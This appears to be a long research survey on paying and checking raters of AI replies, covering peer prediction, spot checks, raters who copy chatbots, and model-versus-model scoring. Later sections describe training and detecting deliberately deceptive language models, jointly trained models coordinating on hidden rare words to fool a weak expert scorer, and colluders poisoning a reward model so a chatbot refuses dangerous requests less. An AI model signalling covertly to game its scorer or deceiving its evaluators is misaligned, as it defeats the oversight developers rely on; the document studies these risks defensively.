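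Questions chosen this way tend to be easy, because a reward model is most certain about easy cases. A rater who skims may get them right while missing a subtle error in another reply. The bonus also rewards raters for agreeing with an existing model, even on mistakes that the experts fail to filter out.

### Spot checks with and without peer comparison

Gao and colleagues, whose 2016 paper showed how raters can coordinate on a shared cue such as length, proved that combining the two approaches, with peer-based payments for unchecked answers, often increases the number of checks needed. They compared two schemes that check each answer with the same probability and pay checked answers for agreement with the trusted judgement. For unchecked answers, the plain scheme pays a fixed sum and the combined scheme uses a peer-based payment.

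Under the plain scheme, nobody's fee depends on another rater's answers. If reading is worthwhile for Ana, it is worthwhile whatever the others do, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The combined scheme aims only to make honesty the equilibrium that raters prefer. It still needs more checks than the plain scheme, because the checks must also outweigh what raters could earn if they all followed the same cue.

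Suppose half the replies are acceptable and half are long, but length is unrelated to quality. Raters earn $5 for each checked answer they get right. In the combined scheme, they also earn $1 per point on unchecked answers under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which rewards agreement beyond chance. If all raters judge by length, they score 0.50 points per reply, compared with 0.32 if they all read the replies and are right 90% of the time.

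| Scheme | What the checks achieve | Share of answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reading pays, whatever the others do | 5% |
| Combined | Raters are better off if they all read than if they all go by length | 13% |
| Combined | A rater gains by reading even if everyone else goes by length | 24% |

The last figure is the highest because a lone reader gives up 50 cents on every unchecked answer. If the organiser checks a share *p* of answers, a reader earns an extra 0.40 × $5 × *p* from the checks. This must cover the 10 cents of effort and the lost 50 cents × (1 − *p*), which it does once *p* reaches 24%.

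The theorem applies whenever raters who follow the cue would earn more than honest ones if there were no checks. Gao and colleagues show that this is true of all the peer-based rules they knew of that work for any group of three or more and don't require knowledge of respondents' beliefs, though for some of these rules the proof needs mild extra conditions. Jurca and Faltings's payments for near-agreement are outside this class, because the organiser must know what respondents believe. Some members of Gao's team had already used the plain scheme for three years in a large university class, where students graded one another's work and teaching assistants checked a share of it, and reported that it worked well.

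The comparison relies on trusted evaluators, who Gao and colleagues assume may make random errors but are unbiased and have no stake in the result. Gao and colleagues also assume that careful reading predicts the trusted judgement better than the cue does, by enough to justify the effort. If busy staff tend to approve long replies, a worker who judges by length might match them 80% of the time. Reading would then raise the match rate by only 10 percentage points, and the minimum bonus would rise from $5 to $20.

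The paper also treats rewards as free to the organiser, as grades and website badges are. A poll organiser pays in cash and may care more about its total budget than about the number of checks. Xu and colleagues therefore ask how much it costs to get raters to make a given effort when they compete for prizes. The cost depends on how strongly a rater's score responds to effort compared with its random variation. They rate a peer-based rule by the share of tasks an organiser would have to spot-check to motivate raters equally well. They cite Zhang and Schoenebeck's earlier finding that some peer-based rules are about as sensitive to effort as spot checks on 20% of tasks, provided raters are already working fairly hard.

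Xu and colleagues say that their results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim in the 2016 paper's subtitle that peer prediction "makes things worse". "Qualify" is the better word, because their model assumes that raters honestly report whatever they see, so nobody can coordinate on a cue. Peer comparison may be a cheap way to get more effort from people who already read the replies, but it doesn't help an organiser who fears that raters have stopped reading.

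### When an AI assistant does the work

Golden questions that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too. Suppose raters can see an AI assistant's verdict on each reply, and copying it matches the trusted judgement 88% of the time. Careful reading still costs 10 cents and matches 90% of the time, so it adds 2 percentage points of accuracy instead of 40. With 5% of answers checked, the bonus must be at least 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.02) = $100, and the average fee rises from 22.5 cents to $4.50 per reply. The bonus rises to $200 if copying matches 89% of the time, and at 90% no bonus will persuade a rater to read.

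Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, call this incentive collapse. In their model, raters start from the assistant's answer and can correct its mistakes, so if the assistant errs with probability *p*, reading can add at most *p* to a rater's accuracy. For a rater who catches every error, the minimum bonus in the example is $2/*p*, which is $20 if the assistant errs 10% of the time and $200 if it errs 1% of the time. They prove that whenever pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. The result covers golden questions, spot checks and payments for agreeing with independent raters.

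They also prove that more complicated rules can't avoid the problem, although the payment might then grow only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. However, the proof assumes that the organiser uses the same rule whatever the assistant's error rate. An organiser who can adjust the rule to the error rate could pay one large bonus for a perfect record on many checked answers. If the assistant errs 1% of the time, someone who copies it has a 37% chance of getting 100 checked answers right. If 5% of answers are checked, a rater has to judge 2,000 replies to have 100 checked, and reading them all takes $200 worth of effort. A bonus of $316, or 16 cents per reply, would make reading worthwhile for someone who never makes a mistake. Few human raters could be that accurate, and the number of checks must rise as the assistant improves.

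The idea comes from work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton business school. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that firms may reasonably prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people alert, or may give up on oversight and accept occasional failures. Oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also blames badly designed incentives for excessive reliance on AI advice. It argues that even fully informed, rational people would rely on it too much, so better training or explanations would not solve the problem.

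### Tasks built so that the assistant errs

Yin and colleagues propose making the assistant give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks. The organiser knows the right answers to these tasks and pays a bonus only to raters who give them. Raters who copy the assistant never earn the bonus, so the reward for reading no longer depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes on its own. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and careful readers catch 90% of the planted errors, a bonus of $2.22 makes reading at least as profitable as copying.

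In the model, raters choose only how much effort to make. But in a yes/no poll, a rater could also give the opposite of the assistant's answer every time. This would get every sentinel right and earn 11 cents per reply without any reading, while a careful reader would earn 10 cents, only just enough to cover the effort. The organiser can prevent this by also paying the bonus on ordinary golden questions, where the assistant is right. If half the checked items are sentinels and half are ordinary golden questions, copying the assistant, contradicting it and tossing a coin all give 50% accuracy. Reading gives 90%, so with 5% of replies checked in total, the minimum bonus is again $5, however good the assistant is.

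Yin and colleagues tested sentinels together with a method for sending people the items on which the AI's prediction is least reliable. One test used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate how many Americans approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election. The combined method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives for an equally precise estimate. In a test on protein data, it saved about 70%. But both tests used simulated raters, who responded to bonuses according to the model's own formula, so the savings are estimates of what the method could achieve if real people behaved the same way. The model also assumes that all raters are equally able and that the organiser knows how effort affects their accuracy.

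Sentinels also require the organiser to control the assistant, because a rater who pastes the reply into their own chatbot will get its usual answer without the planted error. The organiser could instead look for replies that popular chatbots misjudge, but Yin and colleagues warn that adding many of these may make the tasks unrepresentative. A new version of the chatbot might also judge them correctly. Even when the organiser controls the assistant, some honest raters may believe the planted errors.

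### Questions without a right answer

All these methods assume that a trusted person's judgement is correct, but when the task asks for an opinion, that judgement may be just another opinion. Liu and colleagues give the example of two replies to the question "What is the history of the bed?", neither of which is clearly better.

If 95% of careful people prefer reply A, a careful rater will agree with an expert about 90% of the time, while someone who clicks at random will agree 50% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, the careful rater will agree with the expert just 52% of the time. With 5% of answers checked, the minimum bonus is about $5 in the first case and $100 in the second, even without an AI assistant.

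*How Humans Help LLMs* estimates how many answers an expert would have to inspect to tell whether a rater is paying attention to enough of the items. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 answers per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. It needed far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. If each rater produces 1,000 answers a week, experts would have to inspect a few hundred of those. A developer with enough experts for that could have them do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

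The paper suggests showing raters some of the same items twice and checking whether their answers match. This doesn't impose anyone else's opinion and needs no experts. But the calculations assume that inattentive people answer at random, and someone who always picks the longer reply would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that even people who pass attention checks can contradict themselves.

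Paying for agreement with an expert can also make raters hide their opinions. In the reply poll, people who dislike the reply still expect 60% of others to find it acceptable. If they think there is also a 60% chance that the expert will, then with 5% of answers checked and a $5 bonus, saying "yes" earns them 5 cents more on average than saying "no". The scheme is output agreement with an expert in place of a fellow rater, and it hides minority views for the same reason. If the expert follows a written company policy, raters will learn to apply that policy, which is useful only to a developer who wants them to stand in for its own staff.

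### When to use both methods

An organiser can check whether raters read the replies, without judging their opinions, by mixing in some clear-cut cases for which it has trusted judgements, such as a reply that answers a different question from the one the user asked. Raters earn a bonus for getting these right and a flat fee for everything else. They can't tell which kind of reply they have until they have read it, and by then they have nothing to gain from hiding their opinion. This scheme doesn't reward raters for thinking hard about difficult cases, but for most polls about AI replies it seems a better starting point than peer-based payment.

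Peer comparison becomes more useful when trusted judgements are scarce and the questions have fairly clear answers. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that arranges raters in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and raters in each lower layer earn their fee by agreeing with raters in the layer above. This gives the top layer a reason to read the replies, which in turn gives the layers below a reason to read them, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If half the replies are acceptable and top-layer raters are right 90% of the time, a careful rater in the second layer matches them 82% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. A prize of about 31 cents per match is enough to make reading worthwhile. The scheme requires everyone to know which layer they are in.

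If the organiser adds a peer-based payment to everyone's fee, that payment should be small. Suppose the organiser checks 10% of answers and pays $5 for each correct one. Reading then earns an extra 20 cents per reply from the checks, or 10 cents after the cost of effort. If everyone else judges by length, a reader loses 0.50 points on each of the 90% of replies that nobody checks. Reading is still worthwhile if the peer-based payment is no more than about 22 cents per point. Above that, following the crowd earns more, and the organiser has to buy more checks to make reading worthwhile again. It might need fewer checks if it concentrated them on suspicious patterns, such as unanimous answers or approval that closely follows length, an approach that Gao and colleagues leave to future work.

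## When respondents use language models, or are language models

Raters who paste chatbot replies into the same AI assistant and copy its verdict will mostly agree with one another, even if they have never been in contact. The verdict works like the shared cues described earlier, such as a reply's length, but it predicts honest raters' answers better because it is partly related to quality.

Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, each say yes to 70% of replies and agree on 80% of those they share. Suppose a popular assistant also approves 70% of replies. It gives the same verdict every time on 90% of replies and picks yes or no at random on the rest. If Ana and Ben each copy it in a separate session, they agree on 95% of shared replies. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which deducts the agreement expected by chance, they earn 0.95 − 0.58 = 0.37 points per reply, compared with 0.22 for honest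 answers.

Copying the assistant's verdicts is tempting even when no one else does it. Suppose honest raters accept 82% of the replies that the assistant approves and 42% of those it rejects. A copier then agrees with an honest rater on about 75% of replies and earns 0.17 points. At $1 a point, reading the replies earns only 5 cents more, so raters will copy if avoiding the effort is worth more than that to them. Once about a fifth of raters copy, copying pays more than reading, even before counting the effort saved.

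### How common copying is

In the best-known estimate, a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues found that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models when asked to summarise texts (cited in Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*). Language models are much better now, so the share may well be higher.

Comparable figures for rating work are hard to find. Detectors of machine-written text look for patterns in style and vocabulary, so they don't work on yes/no answers. The dismissals of OpenAI contractors show that some raters let AI tools do their work, but they don't show how many.

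### Paying only for agreement that the assistant doesn't explain

Zhang and colleagues propose that the organiser consult the assistant too. Their method extends correlated agreement, the rule that treats two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance. For Ana, it works like this:

1. The organiser has a language model answer the questions that the raters answer.
2. It sorts the questions into groups by the model's answer. In the reply poll, one group holds the replies that the model approves and the other holds those it rejects.
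3. For each of Ana's questions, it picks another rater who answered the same question, such as Ben, and adds a point if their answers match.
4. It then picks another question from the same group that Ben answered, and deducts a point if his answer there matches Ana's answer to the first question.
5. It averages the results within each group and weights the groups by their size.

If Ana and Ben both copied an assistant that always gave the same verdict, all their answers within a group would be the same. They would match on different replies as often as on shared ones, so they would score zero. A real assistant varies a little from one session to the next, so copiers keep a small part of their score. The scores in the example above change as follows.

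| Raters compared | Agreement on shared replies | Points after deducting chance agreement | Points after also sorting by the assistant's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Both copying | 95% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| One honest, one copying | 75% | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Someone who copies among honest raters now gives up 13 cents per reply instead of 5. Raters who don't mind reading would gain by copying only if about 85% of the others did so. The method makes universal copying much less profitable, but it remains an equilibrium because, if everyone else copies, a copier earns 4 cents and a lone reader earns 2.

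Honest raters also earn less than before, as they do when the organiser sorts replies by the type of request. If an assistant predicted people's opinions almost perfectly, raters would earn almost nothing for reading. The organiser would then have to raise the price per point, much as it has to raise the bonus for golden questions when assistants become more accurate.

### When the method works

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way of using the assistant, but requires the organiser's sample to account for nearly everything that copied answers have in common with one another and with the truth. The weaker one covers only raters who skip the reading on some or all questions and copy or answer at random instead. It requires only that, within the groups, two honest raters agree more strongly than two copiers do, and more strongly than a copier and an honest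 rater do.

The stronger guarantee matters when raters read the reply and then ask the assistant too. Suppose they say yes whenever either their own opinion or the assistant's verdict is yes. In one version of an example from the proof, raters who report their own opinion earn 0.28 points per question, while those who combine it with the assistant's verdict earn 0.32. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies too complicated to be common. Still, a rater who has doubts about a reply may well ask an assistant and defer to it without meaning to cheat, and the organiser would then be paying careful people to mix a machine's opinion into their own.

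Both guarantees also assume that people's opinions and the assistant's answers are connected only through the correct answer. That may not hold for judgements of AI replies, because a confident tone could sway both people and models.

Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions on two collections of human ratings. In one, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited through Prolific used a five-point scale to compare two AI replies to the same request. There were 10,461 pairs of replies, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then answered the same questions three times each.

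The condition for the stronger guarantee failed because separate answers from the same model usually still showed some agreement after the researchers controlled for a third answer from that model. When the organiser and the copiers used the same model, the weaker condition held with one exception. This was GPT-4 on the comparisons of AI replies, where the remaining agreement was 0.26 between two GPT-4 answers and 0.23 between two people. Random answers score about 0.05 on this measure. The exception is important because this dataset is the closest to AI feedback and GPT-4 was the best-known model tested.

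### How well it finds copiers

Nobody knows which workers in these collections cheated, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheats. Some copied a model's answers, some answered at random, and some gave the most common answer 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The share of each kind ranged from 0 to 20%. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen original worker would outscore a randomly chosen cheat. A score no better than chance would give 50%. These are the averages when the copiers and the organiser both used GPT-4.

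| Ratings | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, sorted by the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Comparisons of AI replies | 65% | 70% | 85% |

For the comments, sorting by GPT-4's answers adds only a point or two, but it adds about ten points when the copiers use one of the three smaller models, such as Mistral. For AI replies the improvement is large, and even larger with unfavourable mixtures of cheats. In the worst tenth of trials, ordinary correlated agreement reached 43% at most, so it tended to rank the cheats above the original workers. The new score was at least 77% in nine trials out of ten.

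The score worked for GPT-4 on AI replies even though the weaker condition had failed there, probably because copiers never made up more than a fifth of the workers, so most copiers were compared with people and not with one another. The score might favour copiers if most raters in a project copied GPT-4.

The organiser needs the model's answers to only some of the questions. With answers to half of them, the new score beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the cases tested, and sometimes a fifth was enough. But an older statistical method, which estimates each worker's error rate from the answers alone, did better than the new score on AI replies when the copiers used GPT-3.5 (96% against 91%).

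Even at 85%, a cheat outscores a genuine worker about one time in seven, so a low score justifies checking someone's work more closely but not dismissing them. Some of the original workers may have been cheating too, since Prolific workers could already use chatbots when the comparisons of AI replies appeared in 2024. That would make the method look worse than it is.

### When raters use a model that the organiser didn't sample

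The method depends on the organiser sampling the same model that the copiers used. When the organiser sampled a different one, the copiers often kept much of their agreement with honest raters. In the example with Ana and Ben, suppose the organiser consults another assistant, which agrees with theirs on 80% of replies and predicts honest opinions equally well. Two copiers would then earn about 0.25 points per reply and two honest raters 0.15, so copying would again earn more.

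Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score once for each model that raters might be using and keeping the lowest result. They tested this with copiers who each used one of two models the organiser had sampled, and the score remained more reliable than the alternatives. The method doesn't help against a model missing from the list, such as a new release that raters start using before the organiser samples it. They add that copying is less of a problem if every cheat uses a different model, because the cheats' answers then have less in common with each other and are easier to tell apart from other raters' answers. The method is therefore weakest when many raters copy from the same unlisted model.

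They also tried the idea on written opinions, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers, recording whether the reviewer was positive, negative or silent about matters such as clarity and novelty. Before comparing a review with other people's, the researchers removed whatever it had in common with an AI-written one. This identified fake reviews better than comparing the reviews directly, but the theoretical guarantees don't cover it.

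The method also assumes that people remain the standard. If language models became much better than people at a task, the agreement between people that the models couldn't explain might consist largely of shared mistakes, and the organiser would be paying people for those mistakes.

So far the score has only been used to sort existing answers. None of the workers in these collections were paid according to it, so it is unclear whether such payment would make people copy less.

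### Using a small model to score larger ones

In other polls, the respondents are language models by design. A developer may want to know which of several models answers a difficult question truthfully when nobody can check the answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen use peer prediction for this. The participants are the models that answer the questions, and a separate model, the expert, helps to score them. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.

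For each question, every participant takes a turn as the source, whose answer earns the score, and every other participant takes a turn as the target. The expert estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score from this round is

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 10% at first and 25% after reading the source's answer. The source earns ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92. If a misleading answer had lowered the probability to 5%, the source would have lost 0.69. The total score is the sum of these amounts over all targets and experts.

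The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions separately. It includes three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The program calculates the probability that the expert would write Bob's exact answer to the new question. Since the answers run to hundreds of words, the score depends on the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

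The researchers prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. Even if beliefs vary only moderately (I₀ + L₀ = 1 in the theorem's notation), a question with four possible answers would need about 720 participants and 720 experts to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 points with 95% confidence. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence for the method, but this theorem does little to explain it.

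### Retraining a deceptive model

For that experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair it without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The researchers used its scores to form 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring answer in each pair.

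This restored most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with a model as judge, which graded each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the tiny expert did better than both a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters.

They then tested how well both methods distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. The participants had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts and judges between 135 million and 7 billion. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, and generally improved as the size gap grew. According to the researchers, this is because a weak expert, unlike a strong one, can't work out the target's answer by itself and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source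 does more damage to the weak expert's predictions and loses more points.

But size isn't the whole explanation. A further test measured how often an honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the expert and a much smaller one as the participant, the honest copy won on 81% of questions, although the theory implies a weaker expert should work better. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and a 7-billion-parameter participant from the same family, it won on only 44%. The researchers recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one.

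The choice matters even more if the developer wants correct answers, not just honest ones. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between a participant's score and the correctness of its answer was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. With judges, the correlation rose with model size, reaching 0.24 at 7 billion parameters. A developer with a judge about as capable as the models it grades may therefore be better off using the judge.

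### Models that grade one another's verdicts

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction to improve answers without retraining. One model, the generator, answers a set of questions, and three others, the discriminators, each judge whether each answer is correct. The discriminators earn points by Kong's determinant rule, which rewards pairs of respondents for agreeing on some yes answers and some no answers across at least four questions. The generator earns a point when its answer fits the majority verdict.

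After each round, the program adjusts the probability of each verdict:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × gradient).

The gradient for a verdict measures how much a discriminator's expected points would rise if it gave that verdict more often. The step size, η, is 0.1 in the experiments. If a discriminator outputs "correct" with probability 60%, and the gradient is 2 points higher for "correct" than for "incorrect", the probability rises to about 65%. The program repeats this ten times on batches of eight questions.

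Chen and colleagues prove that each discriminator's average points approach those of the best fixed strategy, and that the discriminators eventually settle on honest verdicts. But the proof assumes that they start out nearly honest and that the game has a single equilibrium. Under Kong's rule, discriminators who all answer at random are also in equilibrium, and those who all reverse their verdicts earn as much as honest ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the game makes dishonest models honest.

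The experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on questions with known answers, and used those answers only to measure the results. The table compares the majority verdict after the game with the best of four other methods and with the best single discriminator before the game.

| Test | Best other method | Best single discriminator before the game | Majority after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
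| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial, but the other methods also took a majority vote, in which two weak discriminators could outvote a strong one. The gain on ARC-Challenge falls from nine points to four when the comparison is with the strongest discriminator alone. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

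Most of the improvement came from the two weaker models. On ARC-Challenge they rose from 57% and 60% to about 86%, while the strongest rose from 83% to 85%. (The paper's text describes this model as the weakest, but in the paper's results it started with the highest accuracy on three of the four tests.) Agreement with a better-informed peer could explain much of the improvement. In one of the paper's examples, though, all three discriminators wrongly rejected an answer before the game and accepted it afterwards. Agreement with a peer can't easily explain that change, because no discriminator gains by being the only one to depart from a unanimous verdict.

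### What model respondents can tell an organiser about people

A program adjusts these models directly towards higher scores, so they don't need to understand the payment rule or believe it is fair. People do, and in the trick-or-treat experiments many either coordinated or answered almost at random. Effort is also no burden to the models, so the experiments can't show whether a peer-based payment would persuade a rater to read a chatbot's reply.

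They do show that a score based only on other respondents' answers can detect deception, at least on questions of fact. Opinion polls are harder. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the correlation between a subject's average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics but only 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. The researchers suspect that the models' beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. An organiser who asks whether a reply is tactful should expect a correlation closer to the one for the humanities.

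The danger from a dishonest majority probably applies to people too, because it comes from the scoring rather than from how models think. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceptive model scored less than the honest ones. When two or three of the four were deceptive, they scored more than the honest ones, although nobody had trained them to coordinate. With a much smaller expert, a deceptive model would on the whole have gained by switching to honesty, even when three of the four were deceptive.

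### Models that share training data

Language models that run separately can still make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and developers often train one model on another's output. Chen and colleagues assume that their discriminators' opinions are independent once the correct answer is known, because each model runs separately. But one of the discriminators is the same Qwen model that generated the answers, and another, judging by its name, is also built on a Qwen model.

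If three discriminators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and you can't tell from their agreement alone which case applies. In comparisons of AI replies, Zhang and colleagues found that between 0.06 and 0.20 of the agreement between different models' answers remained after they accounted for one model's answers, compared with about 0.05 for random answers. This is only weak evidence of shared mistakes, because some of the remaining agreement could be due to both models being right.

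The proofs that honesty is a respondent's best strategy can still hold when models share training, because honesty here means reporting one's own judgement, even if it is wrong. If two models have learned the same misconception, each does best by stating it, and each earns points because the other's answer is easy to predict. The developer then gets a wrong answer even though the payment rule works as designed.

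Using different models reduces this risk. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* repeated its tests with honest and deceptive versions of models from three developers, and with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. Small experts still did best. These tests show that the score doesn't depend on the honest models being copies of one another, but they don't show that it can detect an error all the honest models share.

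### Models that train together

Joint training is a greater threat, because the models could learn conventions that raise their scores without making their answers more truthful. For each question, two participants might learn to end their answers with the same rare word, determined from the question by a rule too complicated for a small expert to work out. The expert would give the word a probability of perhaps 0.1% at first and 90% after seeing it in the source's answer. The word alone would add ln(900) = 6.8 points, far more than the 0.92 for the informative answer in the earlier example.

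The proof excludes this by assuming the expert knows how the participants choose their answers. An expert that knew how they choose could predict the word by itself, so giving that word would earn nothing. A weak expert is easier to fool in this way, although its weakness helps it against ordinary deception.

Nothing like this happened in the retraining experiment, but it was unlikely to, because the researchers scored one fixed set of answers and trained on the results, so the participants never adapted to one another over many rounds. In the game by Chen and colleagues, the models do adapt to one another, but they can change only how often they say "correct" or "incorrect", so they can't develop secret words. The weak point in that game is the generator, which earns points for answers that the discriminators accept and so can learn to exploit any blind spot the discriminators share.

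A developer that trains models this way could keep the participants' updates separate and regularly replace the expert with a model from another family. It could also hold some questions with known answers out of training. If scores keep rising while accuracy on those questions stops improving, the models have probably learned to predict one another without relying on the truth.

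## Respondents who want to change the result

The payment rules and checks described so far rely on respondents wanting their fee. Someone with an outside stake, such as a rival developer's employee who wants a chatbot to get poor ratings, may accept a lower fee to change the result. How much such people can change it depends on how many answers they control and how the organiser combines the answers.

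### When a false answer is worth the lost fee

By lying, a rater gives up the truth-telling margin, and gains only if the lie changes the result. Honesty therefore pays best as long as

truth-telling margin > outside stake × chance that the answer changes the result.

Suppose nine raters judge a reply by majority vote, and each honest rater independently has a 60% chance of saying "yes". If all nine are honest, the majority says "yes" 73% of the time. A rater who likes the reply but says "no" changes the result only if the other eight split evenly, which happens 23% of the time. If an honest answer earns that rater 10 cents more on average than a lie, lying pays only if a "no" result is worth more than 43 cents to them.

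Raters who want the same result can achieve more by colluding. The last column of the table assumes that all the colluders privately like the reply, and shows how much a "no" result must be worth to each of them before that rater gains by lying.

| Raters who always say "no" | Chance of a "yes" majority | Stake above which lying pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | |
| One | 59% | 43 cents |
| Two | 42% | 21 cents each |
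| Three | 23% | 14 cents each |

If only one of the three colluders cares about the result, that person can also pay the other two to go along. In the table, each lie costs the full 10 cents, but under a peer-based payment colluders may lose less by matching one another's answers, or even earn more than honest raters.

A larger group protects the result against a few individuals. With 99 raters, one answer decides the majority only about 1% of the time, so a rater acting alone gains from lying only if their stake in the result is more than about $9. Two colluders lower the chance of a "yes" majority from 98% to 96%. But 22 colluders, the same share as two in nine, lower it to 22%. In a very large poll, the majority changes once more than a sixth of raters always say "no". Adding raters therefore doesn't help against a labour supplier that controls a fixed share of the workforce.

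The organiser can't see outside stakes, so it doesn't know how large the margin should be. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) studies a similar problem. A city asks experts how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies, and others own land that the barriers would make less valuable. The city pays them for accuracy once it knows whether the flood came. The paper proves that no finite budget can rule out manipulation.

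This is because a slight exaggeration costs almost nothing. Suppose an expert gains $1 from the city's decision for each percentage point of exaggeration, and loses 5 cents times the square of the number of points in accuracy payments. Exaggerating by 10 points is then best, since it gains $10 and costs $5. If the city doubles the accuracy payments, the best exaggeration falls to 5 points, but no payment brings it to zero. When spending follows the average forecast, the worst distortion is roughly proportional to

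(total outside stakes / payment budget) × (s² / n),

where n is the number of experts and s measures how strongly spending responds to the forecast. Spreading the same budget over ten times as many experts therefore helps as much as a budget ten times as large.

In the reply poll, a large enough margin does stop anyone whose stake is below a known limit from misreporting, because a yes/no answer can't be slightly exaggerated. An answer on a ten-point scale can be, so the problem returns there. Opinion polls also have no later event to score the answers against, and Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer-prediction model that deals with outside stakes.

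### How false votes reach a reward model

Suppose the nine raters choose between replies A and B, and 60% of honest raters prefer A. If the developer records every vote, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. If two of the nine always choose B, A's share of the votes falls to 47% and A ends up 0.13 points behind. The swing is larger if the developer records only each group's majority choice. Over many similar pairs, A would then lead by 1.01 points with honest raters and trail by 0.32 with two colluders in every group.

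If the two colluders sit in one group in twenty and the developer records every vote, A's lead across all the groups falls only from 0.41 to 0.38 points. They can do more damage by concentrating on one kind of reply. A reward model learns which features raters like, so votes against some replies can also lower the scores of similar replies that nobody rated. For example, if the colluders vote against every reply that refuses a dangerous request, the developer's chatbot may end up refusing such requests less often, even though the colluders saw only a small part of the data.

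### Averages, medians and weights

Averaging the ratings gives raters who want to change the result a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters would honestly give a reply 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, which averages 6.4. The first rater can lower the average to 5.4 by giving the reply a 0 instead of a 5. Raters who think the average is too low can give the reply a 10, and almost all the ratings may end up extreme.

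The median, the middle rating when the ratings are in order, removes this temptation. It is 6 whether the first rater gives 5 or 0. That rater could move the median only by giving a rating above 6, which would move it away from the result they want. Stanford's chapter covers a family of such rules for people with single-peaked preferences, where each person has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it.

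However, the median gives people a reason to report the result they want, which may not be their opinion of the reply. The rival's employee wants a 0 and will report a 0. The median does limit the damage. If the employee replaces the rater who would have given an 8, the average falls from 6.4 to 4.8 but the median stays at 6. On a yes/no question, the median is the majority answer, so it gives no more protection than the nine raters already had.

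In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) argue that the median fails when the same raters give feedback over many rounds. In their model, raters state how likely it is that one reply is better than another. The developer combines their estimates, trains a model on the result and later learns which reply customers preferred. Each rater wants as much weight as possible in the combined estimates over all the rounds. Because the median counts only the middle estimate, every rater tries to be in the middle. They all end up giving the same number, which may be unrelated to what any of them believes.

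This failure seems to come from the raters' motives rather than the repetition. The usual argument for the median assumes that people care what the result is. Hao and Duan's raters want their own answers to count, so their answers would cluster even in a single round. That motive may fit someone whose status depends on being influential, but not someone who wants a particular reply to lose.

Averaging fails in their model because inaccurate raters keep the same weight as accurate ones, however long the process lasts. Hao and Duan propose starting with equal weights and updating them after every round:

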